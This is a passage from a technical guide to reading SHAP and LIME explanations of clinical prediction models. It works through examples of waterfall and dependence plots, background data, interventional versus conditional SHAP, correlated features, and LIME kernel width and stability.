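A waterfall plot explains one prediction. It starts at the baseline at the bottom, and each bar raises or lowers the total until it reaches the patient's prediction at the top. For the three-factor patient, it would start at 0.10, add 0.10 for age, 0.15 for blood pressure and 0.35 for lactate, and end at 0.70.

In this plot, low blood pressure accounts for 15 of the 60 percentage points between this patient's predicted risk and the reference patient's. Without low blood pressure, the model would have predicted a risk of 40%, so it is incorrect to subtract the 15 points and conclude that it would have predicted 55%. The running totals between bars are also not predictions for real patients.

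According to SHAP's *waterfall plot* guide, the chart shows ten rows by default, one of which combines the smallest contributions. For a model with 40 features, that row would combine 31 of them, and large positive and negative values within it could cancel out.

Readers also need to check the scale and the outcome. In Padmanabhan and colleagues' plot for a patient with suspected heart disease, the SHAP values sum to −0.19 on the probability scale, which they describe as a risk about 36% lower than average. The predicted risk is 19 percentage points below an average of about 53%, so both figures are correct, but a reader could easily mistake one for the other.

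*Development and validation of an explainable XGBoost model for early mortality prediction* shows waterfall plots for two children, whose predicted risks of death are 14.7% and 88.7%. According to the caption, red bars increase the probability of "the displayed outcome", so red could mean a higher chance of death or of survival, depending on the panel. If the bars are in log-odds, removing a bar of +1 would lower the first child's predicted risk of death by about 9 percentage points and the second child's by about 14.

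### Beeswarm plots

A beeswarm plot shows many patients at once. Each feature has a row, and each patient is a dot in that row. The dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value, and its colour shows the patient's value for the feature, usually red for high and blue for low. Dots pile up where many patients have similar SHAP values.

If the red dots for blood urea nitrogen lie mostly to the right of zero, patients with high urea nitrogen mostly had positive SHAP values for it. Red marks a high feature value, not a high-risk patient. For a feature such as haemoglobin, where low values often go with a higher predicted risk, the red dots may lie to the left. *Prediction of acute respiratory infections using machine learning techniques in Amhara Region* correctly describes red and blue as high and low feature values, but then wrongly states that the probability of infection is higher at the red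 points and lower at the blue ones.

### Dependence plots

A dependence plot covers one feature, with its value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. Each dot is again a patient. If patients with the same feature value have different SHAP values, the feature interacts with others in the model. In the three-factor example, the SHAP value of high lactate is 0.35 for patients with low blood pressure and 0.20 for the rest. Lundberg and colleagues found an interaction between blood pressure and age in a model of deaths over 20 years among 14,407 Americans. A systolic blood pressure of 180 affected the predictions more for younger people than for older people.

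When a dependence plot for age rises, it is correct to write "Older patients in this data set tended to have higher SHAP values for age" but incorrect to write "The model's predicted risk rises as a patient gets older." *A CT-based interpretable machine learning model*, a paper on pancreatic tumours, comes close to this mistake when it states that dependence plots "illustrate how changes in feature values affect model predictions".

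The sickness score shows why this can be wrong. The SHAP value for fever is 0 in patients without fever and +5 or +1 in patients with it, so the fever plot rises. But if a patient with a cough develops a fever, the score falls from 5 to 2. The SHAP value for fever rises from 0 to 1, but the value for cough falls from 5 to 1, which the fever plot does not show.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) plots SHAP values for age from a heart disease model, using one patient and the 50 most similar patients. The values rose with age, but the predicted risk fell when the researchers raised only the patient's age and ran the model again.

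Günther and colleagues show that a dependence plot reliably gives the change in the prediction only if the model is at least approximately additive among the patients shown. They propose changing the feature for each similar patient, rerunning the model, and drawing the largest and smallest changes on the plot. If the band between them is wide, readers should not use the dots to judge how changing the feature would affect the prediction. *A predictive model based on maternal immune-inflammatory markers for ARDS identification*, a study of lung failure in newborns, similarly supplements its dependence plot with separate curves that show how the predicted risk changes as one feature varies.

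SHAP interaction values separate a feature's own effect from the effects it shares with other features. In the three-factor example, lactate has a main effect of 0.20, age has 0.10 and blood pressure has 0. The 0.30 from the combination of lactate and blood pressure appears as an interaction, with half in each feature's row. Blood pressure therefore matters only in combination with lactate, which is not clear from its ordinary SHAP value of 0.15.

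### What a ranking by average size leaves out

A global ranking ignores the sign of the SHAP values, so a feature that raises the output by 0.1 for half the patients and lowers it by 0.1 for the other half ranks the same as one that raises it by 0.1 for everyone. The ranking also understates rare large effects. In Lundberg and colleagues' study of deaths over 20 years, many medical tests had little effect on most people's predictions but a large effect on a few. SHAP's *beeswarm plot* guide suggests finding such effects by sorting features by their largest SHAP value instead.

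The ranking also depends on which patients the analyst includes. Suppose the analyst applies the three-factor model to 100 patients, of whom 50 are old, 20 have high lactate, and 10 of those 20 also have low blood pressure. The average sizes are 0.055 for lactate, 0.050 for age and 0.015 for blood pressure. A sicker group of 100 also has 50 old patients, but 80 have high lactate and 60 of those 80 also have low blood pressure. The averages become 0.25 for lactate, 0.09 for blood pressure and 0.05 for age. Blood pressure moves from last to second, although the model and the reference patient are the same.

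## Choosing background data and handling correlated measurements

SHAP compares one patient with a set of reference patients, called the background data. For each coalition, or subset of the patient's features, it fills in the remaining features with values from the reference patients. Changing the background data can reorder the bars in a SHAP chart even when the patient, the model and the predicted risk stay the same.

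### One patient, two backgrounds

The model in the three-factor example is Risk = 0.10 + 0.20L + 0.10A + 0.30LB, and the patient with high lactate (L), old age (A) and low blood pressure (B) has a risk of 70%. Against a reference patient with none of the factors, the SHAP values were 0.35 for lactate, 0.10 for age and 0.15 for blood pressure.

Now suppose half the background patients have high lactate only and the other half have no factor. For each coalition, the software runs the model with both kinds of reference patient and averages the results:

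| Features with the patient's values | Reference has high lactate | Reference has no factor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| L | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| A | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| L and A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| L and B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A and B | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| L, A and B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Applying the Shapley formula to the last column gives 0.175 for lactate, 0.10 for age and 0.225 for blood pressure. Blood pressure now has the largest bar, followed by lactate. The baseline has risen from 10% to 20%, so the values add up to 50 percentage points instead of 60.

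Explaining the patient against each kind of reference patient separately and averaging the results gives the same numbers. A reference patient who also has high lactate differs from this patient only in age and blood pressure, so lactate's value is 0 and blood pressure's is 0.30. As the share of background patients with high lactate rises, lactate's value falls and blood pressure's rises, and the two are equal when that share is 40%.

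### Which patients to compare with

With all admissions as the background, the bars show why this patient's predicted risk differs from the hospital average, which suits a hospital-wide alarm. A doctor deciding whom to see first on one ward may prefer a comparison with the other patients there. If 10% of all admissions have high lactate and no other factor, and the rest have none, SHAP attributes 0.315 to lactate and 0.165 to blood pressure. If the background is instead an intensive care unit where that share is 60%, lactate gets 0.14 and blood pressure 0.24.

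Using a ward's own patients as background data can hide a major risk factor. If everyone on the ward is old, age gets a SHAP value of zero in this model, even though it adds 10 points to every patient's risk.

With a background of survivors, SHAP values explain how a patient's prediction differs from the average prediction for survivors. Survivors tend to have fewer risk factors, so the baseline is usually lower and the bars for features that raise the predicted risk are longer. Readers could easily mistake such a chart for a list of reasons why patients die.

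Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, suggest choosing a reference that fits the purpose of the explanation. For a rejected loan applicant, they would use a reference of the same age, so that age is given no attribution and the explanation covers only things the applicant can change. A hospital could similarly compare a patient with others of the same age and sex. Sundararajan and Najmi acknowledge that readers then have to understand the reference as well as the attributions. When no single reference is clearly best, they suggest averaging over many.

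The number of reference patients can also change which factor ranks first. The SHAP documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 random rows for tree models, while ModelOriented, which publishes the R package kernelshap, describes 50 to 500 as typical. Suppose half of a hospital's patients have high lactate only and half have none of the factors. If fewer than 40% of the background patients had high lactate, lactate would again rank first. This would happen about 6% of the time with a random background of 50 patients and about 2% of the time with 100.

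For larger problems, the documentation for SHAP's kernel explainer suggests using a single reference value or a clustered summary as the background data. A single average patient can be misleading. If half the patients have a lactate of 1 and half have 4, the average is 2.5. If the model adds a fixed amount of risk for any lactate above 2, the average patient already has that added risk, so SHAP would attribute none of the predicted risk to lactate for a patient with a lactate of 4.

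### Interventional and conditional SHAP

The calculations above combined the patient's known values with whatever values the reference patients had for the other features. This is interventional SHAP. Conditional SHAP instead fills in values that are likely for someone with the patient's known values. The two versions use the same Shapley formula but different coalition values:

Interventional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

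Conditional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S ]

Here f is the model, x_S is the patient's values for the features in coalition S, and X_R is the background patients' values for the remaining features. E is the average, which the condition after the vertical bar restricts to background patients who match the patient on the features in S.

The difference is easiest to see with a duplicate feature. Suppose a model calculates risk as 0.10 + 0.40X1. A second feature, X2, always equals X1, but the model ignores it. Half the patients have X1 = 1, so the average risk is 0.30. For a patient with X1 = 1, the coalition values are:

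| Features with the patient's values | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| X1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| X2 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| X1 and X2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Interventional SHAP assigns 0.20 to X1 and nothing to X2, while conditional SHAP assigns 0.10 to each because knowing X2 reveals X1. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two versions agree only when the features are independent, which clinical measurements rarely are.

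### Credit for features the model never uses

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use almost the same example to argue against conditional SHAP. They distinguish a patient's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the program. Two measurements may always move together in the body, but a user can change one number in the program and leave the other alone. The program's output depends only on the numbers entered. To find out how one of them affects the output, Janzing and colleagues would set it and draw the others from their usual distribution, as interventional SHAP does.

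They also tested both versions on linear models, including some built from smartphone sensor data, and found smaller errors with interventional SHAP. This is weak evidence that interventional SHAP is better, because the tests defined the correct answer as each feature's coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly what interventional SHAP calculates for a linear model. The tests show how far conditional SHAP departs from that definition, but not whether the definition is right.

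Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on data from 442 people with diabetes to predict how far the disease would progress in a year. The model used only three of its ten features: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. Conditional SHAP still gave non-zero values to the other seven.

They also show that conditional SHAP can break down when it looks for exact matches in the data. If no other patient shares any of this patient's values, knowing any one feature identifies the patient. Whichever feature is added first then gets all the credit, and averaging over all the possible orders gives every feature the same value. When they added a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data, even sex and body mass index got identical values. Accepting near matches avoids the problem, but the results then depend on how near a match has to be.

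### Predictions for impossible patients

Interventional SHAP has a different weakness. In the duplicate example, it runs the model on inputs with X1 = 1 and X2 = 0, a combination no patient has. This is harmless if the model ignores X2, but a black-box model trained on both features might use X2.

Suppose a second model makes the same predictions for all real patients but gives a risk of 0.90 when X1 = 1 and X2 = 0, and 0.10 when X1 = 0 and X2 = 1. Interventional SHAP now gives 0.30 to X1 and −0.10 to X2. X2 appears protective only because of a prediction for a patient who cannot exist. Conditional SHAP still gives 0.10 to each.

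Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue in general terms, in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, that a model has learned little about combinations of measurements absent from its training data, so its predictions for them may be irrelevant to real patients but still affect those patients' explanations. They add that someone could exploit this by building a model that discriminates against real people but behaves fairly on the artificial cases that KernelSHAP creates.

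The problem is especially clear when one feature is calculated from others. Karim and colleagues' intensive care model includes both age and age squared. Interventional SHAP could combine an age of 80 with an age squared of 900, the value for a 30-year-old.

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two versions a catch-22, because conditional SHAP has serious problems too. It requires estimating how the unknown features behave for every possible set of known ones, and the extra modelling this takes can introduce errors. Its values also depend on which redundant features the analyst includes.

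To see this second problem in the three-factor example, suppose high lactate and low blood pressure are both very rare and unrelated in the background, so that conditional SHAP again gives about 0.35 to lactate and 0.15 to blood pressure. If the analyst adds an exact copy of the blood pressure feature, lactate's value rises to 0.40, and the original blood pressure feature and its copy get 0.05 each. Blood pressure's total falls from 0.15 to 0.10, although no prediction has changed. Interventional SHAP values would not change if the model didn't use the copy.

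### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither interventional nor conditional SHAP is better for every purpose. They describe interventional SHAP as "true to the model" because it credits only features that the model uses, and conditional SHAP as "true to the data" because it reflects how features vary together.

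In their first example, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan default, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, and set the top features to their averages one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This is expected for a logistic regression, because interventional SHAP measures the effect of moving each feature to its average. The result is still relevant to anyone who wants to know which inputs drive a particular model's output.

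Conditional SHAP did better in the second example. Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. They then trained a lasso, a type of regression that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional SHAP, because conditional SHAP also assigned importance to genes that the lasso had dropped.

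But the team got similar results by combining interventional SHAP with an elastic net, a regression that spreads its coefficients across correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. Researchers looking for promising genes may therefore do better to change the model than to change the version of SHAP.

Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality among 25,535 Americans from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist size. Conditional SHAP also gave credit to body mass index, which the model did not include. They see this as useful for detecting bias, since a model can depend on an excluded characteristic through related features. But Sundararajan and Najmi warn that an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model uses the excluded feature. An auditor therefore has to decide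 whether to ask which inputs the model uses or which characteristics its predictions vary with.

Interventional SHAP is usually the better starting point for a chart meant to explain a clinical model, and Chen and colleagues also recommend it for most explanations of a model. The analyst still has to check how much the SHAP values depend on patients with impossible combinations of measurements. Neither interventional nor conditional SHAP shows what causes a disease, though *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third version that adds assumptions about which features cause which others.

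### What the software computes

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in its conditional form, but their KernelSHAP software approximates it by filling in unknown features as if they were independent of the known ones. Kumar and colleagues point out that the software therefore computes the interventional version, which Janzing and colleagues consider more correct than the conditional one.

Unless the analyst supplies background data, the SHAP package explains tree models with the original TreeSHAP, which its documentation calls path-dependent. Version 0.47 of the package introduced the "auto" setting that makes this choice, so readers may not be able to tell from "default settings" in a paper which version of SHAP values the researchers computed. The tree explainer in shapiq, another Python package, is path-dependent by default. SHAP's explainer for linear models can compute both versions, and *Statistical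 and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) used it to compare them.

Path-dependent TreeSHAP only approximates conditional SHAP. Kumar and colleagues note that it cannot credit a feature that the trees never use, because the trees contain no information about it. In the duplicate example, if a tree splits only on X1, the method would give 0.20 to X1 and nothing to X2, the same as interventional SHAP. Computing full conditional values requires other software, such as the R package shapr, which Janzing and colleagues used in their tests.

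### Creatinine, blood pressures and missing tests

Laboratories calculate eGFR, an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood, from creatinine, age and sex. A model that includes both creatinine and eGFR therefore receives much of the same information twice. Wang and colleagues warn that SHAP can divide credit arbitrarily within such pairs. With interventional SHAP, the split depends on which feature the model happened to use in training. If half the trees in a forest use creatinine and half use eGFR, an effect of 0.20 may appear as two SHAP values of 0.10. Both would rank below a feature worth 0.15, although kidney function contributes more to the prediction. Another model might use eGFR almost exclusively, and creatinine's SHAP value would then be near zero.

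Blood pressures create similar problems. Mean arterial pressure is roughly one third of the systolic pressure plus two thirds of the diastolic, so a patient with pressures of 80 and 50 has a mean of about 60. If interventional SHAP keeps the systolic value of 80 but takes a mean of 95 from a reference patient, the combined record has a mean pressure higher than its peak pressure. An analyst can count how many such combinations the background data produces before deciding whether to trust the separate SHAP values for the two pressures.

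When a laboratory test is missing, the model may receive the training patients' median instead, as with the missing blood pressures in the intensive care study. SHAP then treats the median as a real result rather than as an unknown. Suppose a model adds 0.20 to the risk when lactate is above 2, the median is 1.5, and 30% of background patients are above 2. For an untested patient, lactate would get a SHAP value of −0.06. The chart would show lactate lowering the risk by 6 percentage points, as a reassuring result would, although nobody had measured it.

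Some models include a separate feature that records whether a patient's lactate was measured. Interventional SHAP may then combine one patient's "not tested" with another patient's measured lactate of 6. The background data can also include many untested patients whose missing lactate values were replaced with the median. Restricting the background to tested patients tends to make the comparison group sicker, because doctors often order lactate for people who look ill.

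### A case study of heart attacks

Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023), in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, examined correlated features in models that classified whether people had had a heart attack. They used ten features from 1,500 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and kept 20% for testing. They trained a decision tree, a logistic regression, a support vector machine and LightGBM, a method similar to XGBoost. The four models had comparable accuracy.

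SHAP ranked the features differently in each model. Body mass index came third in LightGBM, seventh in the support vector machine and last in the other two. The article also states that the top three features were the same in all four models, which cannot be true if body mass index was third in only one. LIME also gave conflicting explanations for one participant, with alcohol consumption pointing towards a heart attack in two models and away from it in the other two.

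Salih and colleagues conclude that model choice and correlation among features both strongly affect SHAP and LIME. Their results support the claim about model choice, but they did not test the effect of correlation. All four models used the same correlated features, and none was rerun with the correlation reduced or removed. The rankings may differ between models simply because the models work differently, in which case SHAP could be describing each one accurately.

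The article also demonstrates two remedies, but on a survey of 500 airline passengers rather than the heart data. The normalized movement rate measures how much the order of the remaining features changes when the top feature is repeatedly removed and the model retrained. Lower values mean a more stable ranking. LightGBM scored 0.231 and the decision tree 0.445. The modified index position uses a similar procedure to produce a new ranking, in which ease of online booking rose from fifteenth place to fifth. Both methods retrain the model, so they show how other models would behave without a feature, not how the original model uses it.

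### Grouping correlated features

*Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology* (Yang and Liu, 2026) recommends grouping highly correlated features, such as genes in the same biological pathway, and using conditional SHAP where feasible. When features are grouped within the SHAP calculation, the software either keeps the patient's values for the whole group or replaces them all with one reference patient's values.

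This removes the disagreement in the duplicate example. If X1 and X2 form one group, both versions of SHAP give the group 0.20. The group also gets 0.20 in the second model, despite that model's strange predictions for impossible patients, because the calculation never separates the two features. Adding up the features' separate values afterwards is less reliable. When the analyst copied the blood pressure feature, the two conditional values added up to 0.10, while a group containing both copies would get the original 0.15.

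SHAP's partition masker can automatically cluster features by their correlation, using at most 100 background rows by default. According to the SHAP documentation, the partition explainer gives a group of correlated features the credit it would have had as a single feature. It can also share credit among the features in a cluster, which can be undesirable for tabular data, according to SHAP's *Partition explainer* guide. Clinicians may find groups such as kidney function or blood pressure easier to understand than automatic clusters, which can change with the sample of patients.

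Grouping measurements loses detail. If the model relies heavily on eGFR and an incorrect creatinine result has distorted the eGFR, a single bar for kidney function will not show which number to check. Large effects in opposite directions can also cancel within a group. An analyst can show the group's total first and the separate interventional values underneath, with a warning that how the total is split among them depends on the model.

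Grouping also leaves correlations between groups. Patients in shock often have both low blood pressure and high lactate. If these measurements are in separate groups for circulation and metabolism, interventional SHAP can still combine values that seldom occur together. Putting everything related to shock into one group would avoid this, but the chart would no longer show how much lactate and blood pressure each contributed to the prediction.

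## Fitting a LIME explanation and checking its settings

LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the black-box model's predictions for altered copies of the patient. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced the method in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), where they define the explanation as the simple model g that solves

minimise L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − g(z′) ]²

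Here f is the black-box model, z is an altered copy of the patient's data and z′ is a simplified description of that copy. The weight π(z) is larger for copies that are more like the original. L is the weighted squared error of the simple model g, and Ω is a penalty for its complexity. Usually g is a linear equation, and the analyst limits its number of features.

### From altered copies to coefficients

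For a table of measurements, the standard Python software first divides each continuous feature into four bins, each holding a quarter of the training patients. To make a copy, it picks a bin at random for every feature and draws a value from that bin. It runs the model on all the copies and recodes each value as 1 if it lies in the same bin as the patient's value and 0 otherwise. Copies with more 1s get more weight. Finally, the software selects the features to show and fits a weighted linear regression, whose coefficients become the bars in the chart.

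The analyst can change each of these steps. The defaults below come from the LIME documentation:

| Setting | Default | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Number of samples | 5,000 copies | Random variation between runs |
| Kernel width | 0.75 × √(number of features) | How quickly the weight falls with distance |
| Binning | Quartiles | What each bar refers to |
| Number of features | At most 10 | Length of the chart |
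| Centre of sampling, if binning is off | Average of the training data | Whether the copies cluster around the patient |

LIME's default weighting is much less local than its name ("local interpretable model-agnostic explanations") suggests. When features are binned, a copy that differs from the patient in k features gets the weight exp(−k / 2ν²), where ν is the kernel width. For a model with nine features, ν is 2.25, so a copy that differs in two features gets a weight of 0.82 and a copy that differs in all nine gets 0.41. A copy that differs in every feature gets 41% of the weight of an identical one however many features the model has, because the default width grows with the number of features.

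Having more features makes this worse. With 40 features and four bins each, a typical copy differs from the patient in 30 features, and even the closest of 5,000 copies usually differs in about 20. In *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) show the effect on a model with 100 features, where LIME gave almost every feature a similar, small coefficient and could not separate the important ones from the rest.

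The software also draws each feature independently, so the explanation can depend partly on predictions for impossible patients, as with interventional SHAP.

With the default bins, a bar labelled "lactate > 3.0" estimates how much higher the model's predicted risk is for copies in that bin than for copies outside it. Salih and colleagues describe a LIME coefficient as the change in the outcome for a one-unit change in the feature, which does not fit the default settings. Even with binning off, a coefficient refers to a change of one standard deviation, because the software standardises the features first.

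### How wide the neighbourhood should be

Suppose a model gives a risk of 0.10 when lactate is at or below 4.0 and 0.50 when it is above, and the patient's lactate is 3.8. To keep the arithmetic simple, leave out the bins, spread the copies evenly over a window around 3.8 and fit an ordinary least-squares line:

| Window | Copies above 4.0 | Slope per unit of lactate | Line's risk at 3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
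| 3.7 to 3.9 (±0.1) | None | 0 | 0.10 |
| 3.4 to 4.2 (±0.4) | 25% | About 0.56 | 0.20 |
| 1.8 to 5.8 (±2.0) | 45% | About 0.15 | 0.28 |

With the narrowest window, the LIME explanation suggests that lactate does not matter, although a rise of 0.3 would add 40 percentage points to the predicted risk. The explanation predicts an increase of 17 points for that rise with the middle window and about 4 with the widest.

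The right width depends on the question, because each width describes the model over a different range. A narrow window helps show whether a small measurement error could change the prediction, while a wide one gives the general trend across patients. A straight line cannot represent the jump at 4.0 in either case, and a doctor would learn more from being told where the jump is.

In *LIME and Neighborhood*, Kopper found the same problem with a random forest trained on simulated data with a wave-shaped pattern. At one point on the wave, LIME's slope was −4.5 with a kernel width of 0.08 but averaged +0.64 with a width of 2. In a simulation with three features, widths between about 0.1 and 0.7 recovered the true local effect. Smaller widths gave erratic coefficients, and larger ones gave an average over the whole range.

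Kopper suggests using the smallest width that gives stable coefficients. This is a sensible starting point, but it would fail in the lactate example, where the smallest width gives a perfectly stable slope of zero. It is safer to fit the explanation at several widths and report whether the main bars change. Accepting the default is also a choice of width, because defaults differ between software versions. According to Kopper, the R version uses √(number of features), which is a third wider than the Python default.

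### What the bins hide

In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) derived what the default method converges to as the number of copies grows. Some of their results are reassuring. If the black-box model is linear, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the model's own, and features the model ignores get a coefficient of zero apart from random noise.

They also prove that any two patients who fall into the same bins get the same explanation, apart from noise. In the lactate example, suppose the top bin starts at 3.0 and half the copies in it have a lactate above 4.0. The average risk in that bin is 30%, compared with 10% in the other bins, so LIME gives "lactate > 3.0" a coefficient of +0.20. A patient with a lactate of 3.8 and another with 6.0 both get this coefficient. The model's risk is 10% for the first and 50% for the second, so the first patient's explanation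 shows lactate adding 20 percentage points of risk when the model added none.

Conversely, two patients with similar risks can get very different LIME bars if a bin boundary falls between them. Suppose a model adds half a percentage point of risk per year of age, and ages are spread evenly from 20 to 100, so the quartile bins meet at 40, 60 and 80. A patient aged 61 gets a bar of about +6.7 points for age and a patient aged 59 gets about −6.7, although the model's risks for them differ by only one point.

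Changing the number of bins can remove a feature from the explanation. With five bins, both of these patients fall into the middle one, where the average age equals the average of the other four, so the coefficient is zero. Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated this with a linear model of ten features, where moving from four bins to five brought every coefficient close to zero for the same case.

Kernel width can have a similar effect. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), an earlier paper by the same researchers, analyses a simplified version of LIME that measures distance on the original values. For the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, in which both features matter equally, this version gave coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1 with a kernel width of 1. With a width of 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation. The default version does not have this fault for linear models, but the later paper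 shows a coefficient changing sign with the kernel width for a nonlinear model trained on wine data.

The later paper also finds that LIME can produce misleading artefacts for models built from decision trees, which is particularly relevant to clinical researchers. These models include XGBoost, random forests and the lactate model, which is a tree with a single split.

### Why two runs can give different charts

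LIME draws new random copies each time it runs, so the coefficients vary even when the patient, model and settings are the same. *On the interpretability of machine learning-based model for predicting hypertension* (Elshawi, Al-Mallah and Sakr, 2019) used LIME on a random forest trained with data from 23,095 patients and listed this instability among LIME's drawbacks. It also warns that two very similar patients can get completely different explanations. Drawing more samples does not fix this if the patients lie on opposite sides of a bin boundary.

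Random variation can change the order of the small bars in a LIME chart, though the large bars are usually reliable. For a rough estimate, suppose the linear equation typically misses the model's predictions by 20 percentage points. With 5,000 copies, four bins and roughly equal weights, each coefficient has a standard error of about 0.0065. Two features with true coefficients of 0.030 and 0.025 would then appear in the wrong order in about 29% of runs. With 50,000 copies, this falls to about 4%.

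Visani and colleagues propose two indices to measure this variation, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The analyst runs LIME on the same case several times and compares every pair of runs. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) is the average share of selected features that two runs have in common. If two runs each select seven features and share six, that pair scores 86. The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) puts a 95% confidence interval around each coefficient and counts how often the intervals from two runs overlap.

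Their test used loan applications, not patient data. They trained a gradient boosting model, a relative of XGBoost, on 39,418 applicants with 20 features, then explained one applicant's prediction ten times, using seven features each time. One group of settings gave consistent explanations. A poor choice of kernel width and regression penalty gave a different explanation each time, and both indices showed this inconsistency. The size of the variation will differ in a clinical model, but the check is quick, taking about 10 seconds on a laptop for ten runs and both indices.

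Both indices are hard to interpret without context. Choosing seven of 20 features at random would give a VSI of about 35, not 0. In a nine-feature model, such as Xu and colleagues' heart failure model, LIME's default limit of ten features keeps all nine, so the VSI is always 100. The CSI can be high because wide confidence intervals overlap easily. Analysts should also report the range of each coefficient across runs.

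Fixing the software's random seed makes the chart reproducible, which is useful for publication, but the chart still shows only one random draw. DLIME, which Zafar and Khan designed for computer-aided diagnosis, removes the randomness by using real training patients instead of artificial copies. It groups the patients by similarity, then uses nearest neighbours to choose which group to fit the local equation to. Using real patients also avoids impossible combinations of measurements.

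Visani and colleagues point out that DLIME may approximate the model badly where there are few training patients. This affects patients with rare conditions most. In the lactate example, if all the similar patients had values below 4.0, DLIME would give lactate a coefficient of zero every time.

Another approach keeps the random copies and tunes the kernel width. *OptiLIME* (2020), from the group that proposed the two indices, looks for the most stable explanation that fits the model well enough locally. The analyst still has to choose the minimum acceptable fit.

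### Checking the local fit

LIME's software returns an R² for each explanation, which is the share of the weighted variation in the model's predictions for the copies that the linear equation accounts for. An R² of 0.2 means the equation misses 80% of that variation, so its coefficients are a poor guide to how the model behaves around the patient. A low R² usually comes from interactions between features or changes in risk within a bin. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly nonlinear near the patient, and they suggest showing users an estimate of the fit.

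R² has no accepted cut-off, and a high value does not show that the neighbourhood is suitable. In the lactate example, R² is 0.74 for the ±2.0 window and 0.56 for the ±0.4 window, although the line fitted in the wider window is further from the model's predicted risk at 3.8. In the ±0.1 window, the line fits perfectly, but R² is undefined because the predictions do not vary.

The software also returns the linear equation's prediction for the patient, which the analyst should compare with the model's. The three-factor example shows why the analyst needs both checks. Suppose each factor is present in half of the training patients. With the default kernel width and enough copies, LIME gives the patient with all three factors coefficients of 0.372 for high lactate, 0.100 for old age and 0.172 for low blood pressure, with an intercept of 0.001. R² is about 0.89, which looks good, but the equation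 gives a risk of 64.5% while the model gives 70%.

### Clinical notes and images

For text, LIME makes copies with random words deleted and fits the equation using which words remain in each copy. Ribeiro and colleagues applied this to a classifier that sorted online posts about Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. They found that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. A model trained on clinical notes could rely on a hospital's template in the same way. Deleting words can also reverse a note's meaning, since "no chest pain" becomes "chest pain" when "no" is deleted.

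For images, LIME divides the picture into patches of similar pixels and greys out some of the patches. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a poor classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 12 of 27 graduate students mentioned snow as a possible cue, and afterwards 25 did. LIME might also expose a fault Padmanabhan and colleagues cite in a pneumonia model, which relied on hospital-specific marks on chest X-rays.

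### Choosing between LIME and SHAP

Unlike SHAP values, LIME's coefficients need not add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline. In the three-factor example, their sum plus the intercept differed from the prediction by 5.5 points. LIME also normally explains the predicted probability, while SHAP charts for XGBoost usually show log-odds, so their bars are not directly comparable even when both methods give the same ranking.

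Unlike SHAP values, LIME's coefficients also depend on the kernel width. For the three-factor patient, a very narrow kernel would bring LIME's coefficients close to 0.50 for lactate and 0.30 for blood pressure, which are the falls in predicted risk from correcting each factor alone. SHAP gave 0.35 and 0.15. This can make LIME more useful to someone who wants to know what would change the output, but they can find out directly by changing the feature and rerunning the model.

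Speed is only a limited reason to choose LIME over SHAP. Salih and colleagues describe LIME as much faster, especially for tree-based models, but TreeSHAP was designed to calculate SHAP values quickly for those models. Padmanabhan and colleagues suggest that LIME is often more efficient for large data sets with many features. In those data sets, however, LIME's weights barely distinguish altered copies close to the original case from distant ones, so the faster explanation may not be useful.

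For XGBoost or a random forest with tabular data, SHAP is usually the better choice because TreeSHAP gives exact values that do not vary between runs. LIME is reasonable for text and images, where people can understand words or patches more easily than the model's own inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on product reviews, using readable classifiers that relied on at most ten words per review, and it found more than 90% of those words on average. They used 15,000 altered copies of each review and tuned the settings, so the result is weaker evidence for LIME explanations produced with the defaults.

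LIME can suit a model that the analyst can query but not inspect, although KernelSHAP works there too. For tabular data, the analyst should keep the number of features small, try several kernel widths and bin settings, and repeat the run at least ten times. If the main bars in the chart change across these runs, or the local fit is poor, it is better not to show the chart.

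## Reading attention weights in models of records and notes

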